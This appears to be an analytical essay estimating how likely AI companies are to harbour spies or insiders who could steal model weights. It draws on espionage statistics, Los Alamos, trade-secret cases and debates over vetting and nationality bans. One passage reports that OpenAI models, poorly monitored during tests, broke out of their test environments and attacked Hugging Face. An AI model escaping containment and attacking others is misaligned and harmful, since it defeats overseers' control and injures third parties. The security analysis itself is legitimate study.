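| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 14% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 45% |

With 5,000 people, the company is either fairly safe (a 5% risk) or, in the bad case, almost certainly compromised (99%).

A year with no discovered compromise should make the company less worried, but how much less depends on how likely it was to discover one. If it discovers every compromise, a year without any among 5,000 people lowers the chance that it is in the bad case from 10% to about 0.1%. If it discovers only one in ten, the chance falls only to 6.6%. A company that rarely catches spies therefore learns very little from not having caught one, and this is a better reason for assuming a compromise than any of the interviews.

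Headcount can, however, matter more than the basic formula implies if a company gives access to its most trusted people first. Each newcomer is then a little riskier than the last, so p rises with n. Suppose the yearly rate climbs steadily from almost zero for the first person admitted to 2 in 10,000 for the thousandth. The pool of 1,000 has an average rate of 1 in 10,000 and a risk of 9.5%, as before, but the first 500 have a risk of 2.5%. Removing the last 500 people admitted therefore cuts the risk by about three-quarters, whereas removing 500 at random would cut it by about half.

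This works only if the company can tell whom to trust, and the employers of Montes and Smirnov could not. It is also unclear how much AI companies find out about the people they hire. Coxon says they do no background checks, while Anthropic told the Financial Times that its vetting is strict. Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that checks at hiring can miss threats that develop later. Nahum has a commercial interest in this claim, but Smirnov's case supports it.

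Compromises may also come in groups, because insiders recruit friends or relatives. Laszka and colleagues cite a Carnegie Mellon University model of espionage in which an "ambitious leader", inside or outside the company, persuades employees to give up secrets together. If all compromised insiders came in pairs and the average rate per person stayed at 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance of at least one in a pool of 5,000 would fall from 39% to 22%, since there would be half as many separate events. Each event would be worse, because two friends can approve each other's requests. Anyone who uses past cases to estimate the chance that a company has any compromised insider should count a ring of four spies as one case when calculating p.

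## The case that the risk is small and cutting access costs too much

Restricting access hurts a company even if everyone who can reach the weights is loyal. Engineers wait for permission, and some of the researchers who are shut out will leave to work for someone else. If betrayal is rare enough, the restrictions do the company more harm than the betrayals they prevent would have done.

### How rare spies are in court records

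In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh, an immigration researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, identified 1,485 people convicted of espionage or related crimes, including theft of trade secrets, in the United States between 1990 and 2019. That is about 1 in 6.5 million US residents a year. He argues that the government should act against espionage, but in ways whose benefits outweigh their costs. A Defense Department study by Herbig covers a narrower group, 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences against their country since 1947, or about three a year.

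At Nowrasteh's rate, a pool of 1,000 people would produce a new spy about once every 6,500 years. But most US residents know no secret that a spy would want. If 1 in 100 residents knows one, the rate among those people is 1 in 65,000 a year, and the same pool would produce a spy about once every 65 years.

Convictions also leave out people who were never caught or whose employers settled the matter quietly. Nowrasteh says he "undoubtedly missed a few" convictions, but the undetected cases are a much bigger gap. If one case in ten ends in a conviction, the 65 years become six and a half.

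A sceptic can fairly answer that someone could justify any estimate by assuming enough undetected spies. UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* points out that Coxon gave no evidence for his 90% figure. Someone who thinks the true rate is a hundred times the recorded one needs a reason to believe that 99 cases in 100 go undetected.

### What a person's access has to be worth

If q is the chance that a compromised person succeeds in stealing the weights, and L is the loss if they do, then keeping one more person in the pool for a year adds an expected loss of about p × q × L. The access is worth keeping if its yearly value is greater than that loss. The table uses illustrative values of 20% for q and $10 billion for L.

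| Per-person rate (p) | Yearly value that access must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 in a million | $2,000 |

The figure to compare with these thresholds is what the company would lose if the person had to work without access to the weights, not the person's salary. That loss could be millions of dollars for an engineer who repairs failed training runs, and close to nothing for somebody who can do the same job through an ordinary chat window. At 1 in a million, almost anybody with a real use for access should have it, but at 1 in 10,000 a company would have to justify each person's access.

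The other two quantities, q and L, matter just as much as p. If L is only $200 million, the threshold at a p of 1 in 10,000 falls from $200,000 to $4,000. That L might be realistic for some models, since the company still has its own copy after a theft and may soon replace the model with a better one. But a company can lower q by blocking large transfers, and it can estimate L from its accounts. The dispute is mostly about p because a company has far less evidence for it, and the records of past spies and thieving employees are consistent with estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

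A company's own L also leaves out harm to other people. Someone who steals a model that is good at hacking can use it against hospitals and banks unconnected to the developer. Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. With p at 1 in 10,000, the company's own threshold is $200,000, so an engineer whose access is worth $500,000 a year would keep it. If the company counted everyone's losses, the threshold would be $2 million and the engineer would lose access. Outsiders also gain from faster research, as customers for example, so $2 million is too strict if the $500,000 counts only what the company earns. But there is no reason to expect outsiders' gains and losses to cancel out, and for a model that could do serious damage if stolen, the company's own calculation probably allows too much access.

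### Slower research

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He described this choice without defending it, adding that the companies would rather move fast than be safe even from America's greatest adversaries. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV in November 2026, quoted him alongside five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said employees had warned the company's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company invests heavily in security and called protecting its technology a matter of national importance.

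A better reason for openness than haste is that discussing work freely attracts staff and can lead to breakthroughs. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of this academic research culture for that reason. OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own job. That helps spies, but it also lets researchers find solutions to problems their colleagues have already solved.

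Nobody in the Reuters report estimates how much security slows research. One source said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. That must have delayed other work. The break-even calculation gives a rough idea of how large a delay would matter. If an engineer's work is worth $1 million a year and losing direct access would waste a fifth of it, the access is worth $200,000, which is exactly the break-even threshold when p is 1 in 10,000.

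These drawbacks apply mostly to code and research notes, however. OpenAI says the shared repository doesn't contain its model weights, and few researchers need to copy the weights to discuss them usefully. Even RAND's limits let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights without being able to take them away. The argument from speed is therefore a strong objection to splitting up everything a company knows, but a much weaker one to keeping a short list of people who can copy the weights. Openness is becoming more dangerous even for code, because AI agents can now search through a repository whose complexity may once have put attackers off.

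### Screening by nationality

A company or government could quickly reduce the number of people with access by excluding those from particular countries. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that eleven US senators asked the energy secretary in January 2026 to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, arguing that vetting cannot be enough because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. Although Coxon was certain about spies, he told his interviewer that he did not want a witch hunt and rejected stereotypes about Chinese people. He still expected a ban on Chinese nationals and called it a little sad, "because they are my friends", Infobae reports in Spanish.

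AI companies would lose many people this way. About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Center for Security and Emerging Technology figures cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the country came from China and 37% from the United States, UDN reports.

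Those who object to such screening often point to the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to counter spying and technology theft by the Chinese government. It included cases against academics accused of hiding Chinese connections in research grant applications, and several of those cases failed. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that the charges against the scientist Gang Chen collapsed after 371 days, and that Anming Hu was acquitted because prosecutors could not show that he had misled NASA.

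Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the programme in February 2022, still considered the threat serious. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) called China's government more brazen than ever and said that genuine security concerns had driven his department's work. AIP reported that he had found no racial bias in that work. He objected that grouping cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He had also heard from scientists that the prosecutions were creating a chilling atmosphere for research.

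The evidence on unfairness is suggestive. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may be innocent, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. Its stated caveats are that defendants not convicted of espionage may still have committed it, and that differences in who commits the crime may partly explain differences in who is charged.

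The number of scientists the China Initiative drove away is harder to establish. Samson writes that it accelerated a loss of talent, with yearly departures of Chinese-born scientists rising from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. But the programme did not exist for the first eight of those years, and the last two overlapped with the pandemic. Congress dropped a plan to revive the programme in January 2026, but Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reports that by June the former prosecutor Robert Fisher was saying the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Fisher added that most of the new investigations had not yet led to charges.

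Excluding Chinese nationals would also be a weak security measure. Only 184 of the 1,485 people in Nowrasteh's count (12%) were from China, while 583 were born in the United States, so a ban would have missed most of them. People from China make up much less than 12% of US residents, though, so their conviction rate per person was above average, and biased enforcement may or may not explain the difference. But even if their true rate were ten times the usual one, 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a ban would exclude 999 loyal people for every compromised one, and a foreign service that knew the rule could recruit somebody else. The senators' point about Chinese law doesn't justify the ban, since China can also pressure US citizens.

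Suspicion might even make recruitment easier. Olsen worried that a loss of trust was alienating the communities that the Chinese government targets. If employees who feel under suspicion stop telling the security team about approaches, recruiters can try more people before anyone stops them. In the earlier recruitment model, where 2% of employees would accept an offer, the attacker's chance of success rises from about 4% to 7.5% if the share of refusers who report the offer falls from a half to a quarter. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related argument that a scientist refused a government research grant on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, in rare cases from a hostile state. This argument applies much more to techniques than to weights.

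The United States briefly tried a rule of this kind in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees. According to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, the department apparently issued the order because of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, not because of spying. It lifted the order on June 30, after eighteen days. Someone had also suggested that an earlier executive order bar foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft.

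Just Security argues against excluding foreigners but recommends vetting people according to the harm their access could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts abroad. The few who could move raw weights, and so matter most for theft, would face the strictest checks. A question about continuing contacts in China would fall hardest on people with family there. The vetting may also be difficult to carry out in California, where employers who commission certain background reports must tell candidates about the inquiry and let them request a copy.

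### Fewer people to raise the alarm

Access also lets employees notice problems. In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such reports seriously. Coxon instead made his concerns public when he resigned, accusing both of his former employers of developing AI irresponsibly (Huamani, 2026).

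The "at least one" formula also applies to people who might report a problem. Suppose each person who can see a problem has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is 87% with 100 people and 33% with 20. People like these exposed all three secrets that Grimes studied, and by his formula a smaller staff would probably have kept the Tuskegee study hidden for longer.

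Employees can spot a badly monitored test without being able to copy the model. A company could let 20 people copy the weights and several hundred read the test results and monitoring records. That would remove most of the potential thieves and keep most of the people who could notice a problem. Having more such people might not have helped OpenAI, where two people warned executives in time and the executives went ahead anyway.

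## How often people with state secrets have become spies

Nowrasteh's conviction rate covers a whole country, and most of its residents have no secrets to sell. People a government has trusted with secrets are a closer match for people who can reach model weights. Counting only known cases, roughly one in a million Americans with a security clearance has become a spy in a given year. The yearly rate was much higher among technical staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, at about one in 800.

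### Americans with clearances since 1947

The low rate comes from Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), the fourth study in a series from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. It covers 209 US citizens who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Herbig included people without an espionage conviction, such as those who defected or died before trial, accepted a lesser charge or received immunity, if there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to. Her broad definition of espionage also covers leaks to the press, such as Edward Snowden's, and illegal exports of military technology.

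When they began spying, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Thirteen of the 62 relied on secrets that they, or in one case an accomplice, had remembered or kept from earlier jobs. Another of the 62, Randy Jeffries, was a messenger at a transcription company in Washington. Though he was not authorised to see classified testimony, he was able to take home some that he was supposed to destroy.

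The rate per person is the number of cleared offenders divided by the person-years of clearance. An average of 3 million clearance holders is only a round assumption, because the number has changed a great deal since 1947. Over 69 years, that average amounts to 207 million person-years, so 138 cleared offenders is a rate of about 0.7 per million person-years. The rate would be 1 per million if the average were 2 million holders, and 0.4 per million if it were 5 million.

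| Began spying | Offenders with a clearance | New cases a year | Yearly rate, assuming 3 million holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 1.5 | 0.5 per million |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 5.0 | 1.7 per million |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 1.4 | 0.5 per million |
| Whole period | 138 | 2.0 | 0.7 per million |

The rate in the 1980s was more than three times the rate before or after. A larger number of clearance holders may explain part of the rise, but there would have to have been nearly 10 million of them to explain all of it. Herbig describes an influx of young enlisted men who hoped to make money and usually failed. The authorities stopped 29 of that decade's 74 offenders before they passed anything on. A company that measured p in a quiet decade could be badly wrong about the next one.

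The rate also varies with level of access. Of the 138 people, 95 held a top secret clearance or higher. If a third of all clearance holders were at that level, their rate was about 1.4 per million, twice the average and more than four times the rate for people with lower clearances. People who can copy a frontier model's weights are more like the top secret group than the others.

### Volunteers and long careers

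The argument that attackers' choices matter more than headcount assumes that an outside service recruits the insider. Herbig's tables show how 207 of the offenders began spying: 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. A larger group of people with access contains more potential volunteers and more people with untrustworthy friends or relatives, so on this record nearly three-quarters of the risk should grow with headcount.

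That share is probably too high, because volunteers are easier to catch. Fifty-eight of the 209 began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies spies are likely to contact. Professional recruiters know how to avoid this surveillance. If the authorities are only a third as likely to discover a spy recruited by a foreign service as any other spy, such recruits make up just over half of all spies, including those never caught.

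Of the 155 spies who passed something on, 56 kept it up for five years or more. p counts only new spies, but a company also wants to know whether it has one today. If spies last five years on average and p is small, the chance that a pool contains a spy now is about five times the chance that it gains one in a given year.

Herbig finds it heartening that the share of offenders with such long careers fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 18% among those who began after 1990. Part of the fall is only because her data end in 2015. Nobody who started in 2012 could have spied for five years by then, and a spy who started in 1995 and is still active isn't in the data.

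Some spies were compromised before they had access to any secrets, so a rate per year of access doesn't describe them well. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student. She befriended Ana Montes at the same university, recruited her, and went with her to Cuba for training that included practice polygraph tests. Cuban handlers told another recruit, Kendall Myers, to look for a job with access to secrets, and he found one at the State Department.

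### The rate at Los Alamos

PERSEREC keeps most cases from the Second World War and just after it in a separate database, so the 209 don't include the spies who stole atomic bomb secrets. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, conclude that the Soviet Union had at least four sources at Los Alamos: the scientists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and the Army technicians David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer.

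The four should be judged against the small size of Los Alamos. Its planners expected at most 300 people (Truslow, 1973, *Manhattan District History*). The laboratory soon outgrew that, and the Army filled many of the jobs with its Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of technically trained soldiers. About 29% of these soldiers had college degrees (Spivey, 2025, *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project*).

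The size of the workforce can only be estimated from partial figures. According to a history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Los Alamos had over 1,800 of these soldiers by September 1945, and 42% of the workforce wore Army uniform at the peak. If the 1,800 were the only people in uniform, the whole workforce was about 4,300, but it seems certain that there were other soldiers too, which would make it larger. Truslow mentions about 1,800 directly hired construction and maintenance workers in the summer of 1945, and a contractor who usually had 700 to 1,000 more. Adding these workers to the 4,300 gives roughly 7,000, though this may count some people twice.

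Calculating the rate requires person-years, but these are peak numbers. The Nuclear Museum gives a figure of nearly 475 soldiers by the end of 1943, which roughly fits steady growth from zero in the spring of that year to 1,800 in September 1945. If each group grew steadily over those two and a half years, its person-years are half its peak size times 2.5. The table's figure of 2,500 technical staff is an assumption that combines the 1,800 soldiers with 700 civilians.

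| Group at Los Alamos | Peak size | Person-years | Known spies | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 2,500 | 3,100 | 4 | 1 in 800 |
| Workforce implied by the Army's share | 4,300 | 5,400 | 4 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The same with all construction workers added | 7,000 | 8,800 | 4 | 1 in 2,200 |

Including everybody who worked on the site, even the construction workers, lowers the rate only to a bit more than a third of the rate for technical staff. The rate falls because all four spies had technical jobs. The technical rate is the better guide for model weights, since the people with access are mostly engineers and researchers.

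Chance adds more uncertainty to the rate than the choice of denominator does. The same underlying rate could easily have produced a different number of spies. An observed count of four is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected count from 1.1 to 10.2. For technical staff, that means a rate between about 1 in 2,900 and 1 in 300. Fuchs also fits the calculation badly, because he had spied for the Soviets in Britain before he arrived.

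Los Alamos is a biased example because it comes to mind precisely because spies got in, much as Grimes's three scandals came to mind because they were exposed. A fair sample of wartime secret projects would include some that no spy entered, so the average rate of spying would be lower. But for a company that thinks its weights are among the things foreign states most want to steal, other prime targets are a better comparison than the average secret project.

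The choice between these rates largely determines the conclusion. At 1 per million, the yearly risk of a compromised insider is 0.01% for a pool of 100 people and 0.1% for a pool of 1,000. At 1 in 800, the risks are 12% and 71%.

### Correcting for undiscovered spies

Both rates count only spies whom the public knows about. If d is the share of real cases that ever come to light, then:

true rate = observed rate / d

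If d is one half, the rate for clearance holders doubles from 0.7 to 1.4 per million, and if d is one tenth, it rises to 7 per million. Nobody can measure d directly, because that would require knowing how many spies have not been found. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that the authorities have not made public, and still more that they have not uncovered.

Los Alamos shows how slowly such cases can emerge. Before 1950 the public knew of none of the four. Fuchs and Greenglass became known that year. Hall became known in 1995, when the US government released the Venona decrypts, Soviet cables from the 1940s that American codebreakers had partly deciphered. Seborer became known in 2019. If there were only four spies, d was zero in 1949, 50% from 1950 to 1995, 75% from then until 2019, and 100% since. If a fifth is still hidden, d is 80% today.

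Even the half of the spies who were exposed in 1950 were found largely through a single break in the case. Fuchs confessed, and within months the FBI had arrested his courier, Harry Gold, who led it to Greenglass. Neither Gold nor Greenglass recognised a picture of Seborer or his brother when the FBI later asked. Spies who share a courier tend to be caught together, but one with a separate contact can go undetected after the others are arrested.

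Seborer left the United States in 1951, before any investigator suspected him of spying. The FBI first heard of his spying through Jack Childs, an informant inside the American Communist Party. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer with links to Soviet intelligence, told Childs in 1955 that Seborer had been in New Mexico, and later that Seborer had handed over the formula for the bomb. The FBI couldn't investigate too openly without putting Childs at risk. The evidence stayed in its files until Klehr and Haynes found it four years after Seborer's death, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*.

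A government may know about a spy for decades before outsiders can count the case. Montes told the FBI about Velazquez in 2002, but prosecutors did not unseal the charges until 2013. Herbig's series has grown from 117 people in its first report to 150, 173 and then 209, partly because old cases keep becoming public. Recent spies have had less time to be found, so d is probably lower for them. If each hidden spy had an 8% chance of exposure every year, the public would know of 34% after five years and 92% after thirty.

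The best evidence on d comes from KGB files. In 1947 KGB headquarters told its officers in the United States that they had lost three atomic sources to job changes. Klehr and Haynes identify them as Hall, Greenglass and Seborer. The KGB listed them without knowing which ones the Americans would catch, so the sample doesn't depend on detection. From 1950 to 1995 the public knew of one of the three. That suggests a d of about a third, although a sample of three is weak evidence.

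Rumours are a poor substitute for such records. KGB officers' memoirs in the early 1990s described a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, and some people who studied the subject believed he existed. Klehr and Haynes call Perseus an invention, designed to protect Hall, a real spy who was still alive and had not been exposed. Anyone who added Perseus to the total at the time would have correctly counted another spy but misidentified him.

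Undiscovered spies cannot explain the whole gap between clearance holders and Los Alamos. If the true rate among clearance holders were also 1 in 800, there would have been over 250,000 cleared spies since 1947, or about 3,750 new ones every year, and the public would have learned of only about one in 1,900. That is hard to believe, even on very pessimistic assumptions about how many spies go undetected. Most of the difference must come from who the people were and how badly a foreign state wanted what they knew.

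### Why unreliability is not betrayal

The US military also screens people for reliability, which is easier to observe than loyalty. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, people who work with nuclear weapons can lose that work because of heavy drinking, drug use, mental illness or poor discipline. If the programme removed 3% of them each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the removal rate would be more than 40,000 times the known rate of spying among clearance holders. It would greatly overestimate p, because nearly everyone removed would be loyal.

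Unreliability can still be a warning sign. Jeffries had lost an earlier job as an FBI clerk and had been through several years of drug rehabilitation before he tried to sell documents to the Soviets. But if one person in 10,000 is compromised, and a programme removes 3% of staff, including half of the compromised ones, it might halve p but would also remove 599 loyal people for each spy.

Seborer's record shows a different weakness in security reviews. After the war he worked at a Navy laboratory, and in 1949 its commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk because of his communist associations. A review board overturned the recommendation. The officer was right to suspect him, but none of Seborer's security reviews found any sign that he had already spied at Los Alamos.

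### From government secrets to AI companies

How hard foreign states try to get the secrets is probably the most important factor in applying these rates to AI staff. Most people with clearances know nothing that an intelligence service would spend years trying to get. Soviet intelligence, by contrast, wanted the bomb so much that it gave the project its own codename, "Enormous". The weights of a leading model are worth far more to a rival state than an average classified document, which pushes p well above the rate for clearance holders.

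The Soviets also had help that would be hard to reproduce. Needleman said they had dozens of networks in the United States during the war. Seborer's brothers and sister all moved towards the Communist Party, and one brother was Needleman's assistant. Wartime sympathy for an ally made it easier to justify passing secrets to Moscow. Few AI researchers are likely to feel that way about a foreign government today, so weaker ideological motives put p below the Los Alamos rate. Some of them, though no one has counted how many, do have strong views about who should control AI, and one might leak weights out of conviction without any foreign state being involved.

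Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 offenders, but most earned little from spying. Of the 172 whose payments Herbig could establish, 94 received nothing, often because the authorities stopped them first, and only four made $1 million or more. Somebody who already earns several hundred thousand dollars a year has little reason to risk spying for a few thousand, so high pay should reduce the number of volunteers. It protects less against a state willing to pay tens of millions for weights.

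Weaker vetting raises p. The government investigates people before it gives them a clearance, while AI companies' checks vary and outsiders know little about them. In this respect AI companies resemble wartime Los Alamos, which had to grow quickly. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes how hard it was to recruit people who already had important work, and how the laboratory drew scientists from across the country and the world. Vetting has limits, though, since all 138 of Herbig's cleared offenders had passed it.

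The law probably deters AI staff less as well. Courts gave 21 of Herbig's 209 offenders life sentences, and the Seborer brothers believed they would be executed if they went home. An engineer who copies a company's files is unlikely to expect anything so severe. Technical skill may weaken deterrence further, according to *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?*, a 2024 review of 82 papers by Ruohonen and Saddiqa. They also note that many documented incidents involved system administrators, database operators and programmers. These people also have the most access, so this doesn't prove that they are less loyal, and no public dataset of caught insiders is readily available for calculating a rate.

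Foreign ties have become more important among known spies. Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for 22% of those who began spying before 1980 and about 36% of those who began after 1990. According to the Cato Institute, about 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born people in the United States committed an espionage-related crime each year that was discovered. That is roughly three times the rate for all residents, though some of the difference may reflect where investigators looked. Since so many AI researchers come from abroad, this raises p somewhat, but the effect is small compared with the nearly 2,000-fold difference between the rates for clearance holders and Los Alamos.

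A rough estimate for AI staff can start from the rate of 0.7 per million for clearance holders. Tripling it allows for undiscovered spies, assuming the KGB's list is representative, and then doubling it reflects the higher rate among people with top secret access. If only one in ten of those people knows something a foreign state would work hard to get, and nearly all the spies come from that tenth, the rate for that group is about 42 per million a year, or 1 in 24,000. A pool of 100 people would then have a yearly risk of 0.4%, and a pool of 1,000 would have a risk of 4%.

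The tenfold step is a guess, and the tripling is based on three people. Even so, the result is about a thirtieth of the rate at Los Alamos, and none of vetting, pay or nationality seems to have a large enough effect to close that gap. The rate would reach that of Los Alamos only if a foreign state wanted the weights as much as Stalin wanted the bomb and enough people inside the companies were willing to help it.

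## How often company employees steal or sell secrets

Most people who can reach model weights work for private companies under ordinary employment contracts, which makes them more like engineers at a chip maker than officers with a security clearance in that respect. Thefts from companies can therefore also be used to estimate p, the per-person rate. Each year, US prosecutors bring roughly seven criminal cases against insiders who took trade secrets, and companies file several hundred civil suits against employees. Dividing these counts by the number of people who could have stolen secrets gives an annual rate between 1 in 21 million and 1 in 1,700, depending mostly on which cases and which people are counted.

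### Criminal cases

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes. Theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, means taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that this will harm the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, so helping a private foreign company isn't enough.

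*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), a study with the Chinese American organisation Committee of 100, counts 190 cases and 276 defendants from 1996 to 2020. The National Law Review classifies 31 of those defendants (11%) under economic espionage and the rest under theft of trade secrets. It wrongly describes them all as convicted. Kim's total includes people who were not convicted and others who were still awaiting trial.

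Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012) covers 124 cases up to September 2012, about 115 for theft and nine for espionage. In more than 90% of them, the defendant was an insider, meaning someone who worked for the victim or for one of its vendors or contractors.

All of these counts are incomplete. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, Kim's previous study, covered 136 cases. It relied on a search of court records that missed another 43, nearly a quarter of the known total, most of them probably because clerks had entered the charge wrongly. The pace of prosecution is clearer. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the government brought about seven cases a year until January 2009 and between eight and nine a year over the next eight years.

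Officially, about one case in ten involves a foreign government. The real share is probably higher, because a foreign service is harder to catch than an amateur and its role is harder to prove. Bloomberg Law adds that agents who discover a foreign government behind a theft may have to hand the case to counter-intelligence colleagues, which gives them a reason not to look. Courts can also overturn espionage convictions. *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge threw out seven more, all against a former Google engineer whose theft convictions still stand, while Congress was considering changes to the law's wording.

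In Kim's data, prosecutors accused 46% of the defendants of stealing for people or organisations in China and 42% of stealing for American ones. Many of the Chinese beneficiaries were presumably ordinary businesses, so a foreign state may have been involved in between a tenth and about half of the cases.

### Civil suits

Companies sue far more often than the government prosecutes. They filed over 1,500 trade secret cases in US federal courts in 2025, the most in at least ten years, according to Lex Machina figures in JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* (2026).

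*A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, 2011) uses 394 written decisions by federal district courts to examine whom companies accuse. The decisions are a random sample from 1950 to 2007 and every decision from 2008 that met the study's definition. The columns add up to more than 100% because some decisions involved more than one kind of defendant.

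| Who allegedly took the secret | 1950–2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee or former employee | 52% | 59% |
| Business partner | 40% | 31% |
| Unrelated third party | 3% | 9% |
| Other or unknown | 7% | 5% |

The table is weak evidence about theft by unknown outsiders, because a company can sue only somebody it has identified, and a hacker working for a foreign state is unlikely to turn up in an American court. Almeling and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that fears of espionage by such outsiders may be overblown. The table is better evidence about the people a company already knows, but it may understate the share who are employees, since federal courts may attract a disproportionate number of disputes between businesses.

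### Which workforce to divide by

Suppose about 150 million people work in the United States. If nine in ten of Kim's 190 cases involved insiders, there were 171 insider cases over 24 years, or about seven a year, counting a group of thieves as one case, as with spy rings. For the civil suits, 59% of 1,500 is 885 a year.

| Who could have taken a secret | Number of people | Yearly rate of insider prosecutions | Yearly rate of suits against employees |
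|---|---|---|---|
| All US workers | 150 million | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 170,000 |
| One worker in 20 | 7.5 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 8,500 |
| One worker in 100 | 1.5 million | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

The choice of workforce changes the estimated rate a hundredfold, and the choice between prosecutions and suits changes it by a factor of more than 120. The first row is a poor guide to AI staff, because most cashiers and bus drivers know no secret worth suing over. The last row overstates the rate for civil suits, because it assumes that every accused employee belonged to the 1% of workers with the most valuable secrets. In the 2008 decisions, 31% concerned information about customers, such as lists that ordinary sales staff can often see.

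A better method is to count only software suits and software developers, because developers resemble the people who can reach model weights much more than the workforce as a whole does. Software was at issue in 10% of the 2008 decisions. If that share also holds for the 885 suits, companies sue about 88 employees a year over software. Divided among the country's roughly 2 million software developers, that is 1 in 23,000 a year. This calculation assumes that employees are as common among defendants in software disputes as in others, that the pattern of 2008 still held in 2025, and that the employees who took software were developers.

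### Employees who take files to a new job

Most of those 88 people probably had no recruiter. Bloomberg Law found that many of the defendants in criminal cases stole shortly before leaving their companies. An Intel engineer took details of the company's newest processors just before starting work at its rival AMD, hoping they would help his career there. Prosecutors accused Chunlai Yang, a programmer at the exchange operator CME Group, of downloading source code for about six months before he gave notice, to help an exchange in China.

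The number of thefts like the Intel engineer's depends on how many people leave as well as how many have access. If one leaver in 2,000 takes something valuable and a tenth of the staff leave each year, 1 in 20,000 employees commits such a theft each year. Twice the turnover would double that rate. A company can look for these thefts by checking the downloads of anyone who resigns. A recruited insider, by contrast, has a reason to stay, because the recruiter may want the next model as well.

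Weights are also less useful than designs or source code to somebody changing jobs. An engineer can reuse an idea from old files without telling the new employer where it came from, but would struggle to run a competitor's entire model there unnoticed. So the rate of software lawsuits probably overstates how many people would take weights for a new job. But a foreign buyer could use the weights directly and might pay for them.

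A patient buyer can get around a company's attempt to protect a secret by dividing it among employees. DuPont had a valuable process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and had allegedly kept it secret for more than 50 years, partly by letting most employees know only some of the steps. According to the indictment that Bloomberg Law describes, Walter Liew spent 15 years hiring former DuPont employees who knew different parts of the process. A subsidiary of a Chinese company with government ties allegedly paid his firm more than $12 million. Because the secret was divided, he had to find several people instead of one, which took years, but there were enough former employees to choose from.

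### Recruitment at Twitter

US prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with passing users' data to Saudi Arabia. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships at the company's San Francisco headquarters from 2013 to 2015 (Collins, 2026, *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime's "contemplated effects" can expand venue*). He was not an engineer, so evidently some employees other than those who ran Twitter's systems could also get at such data.

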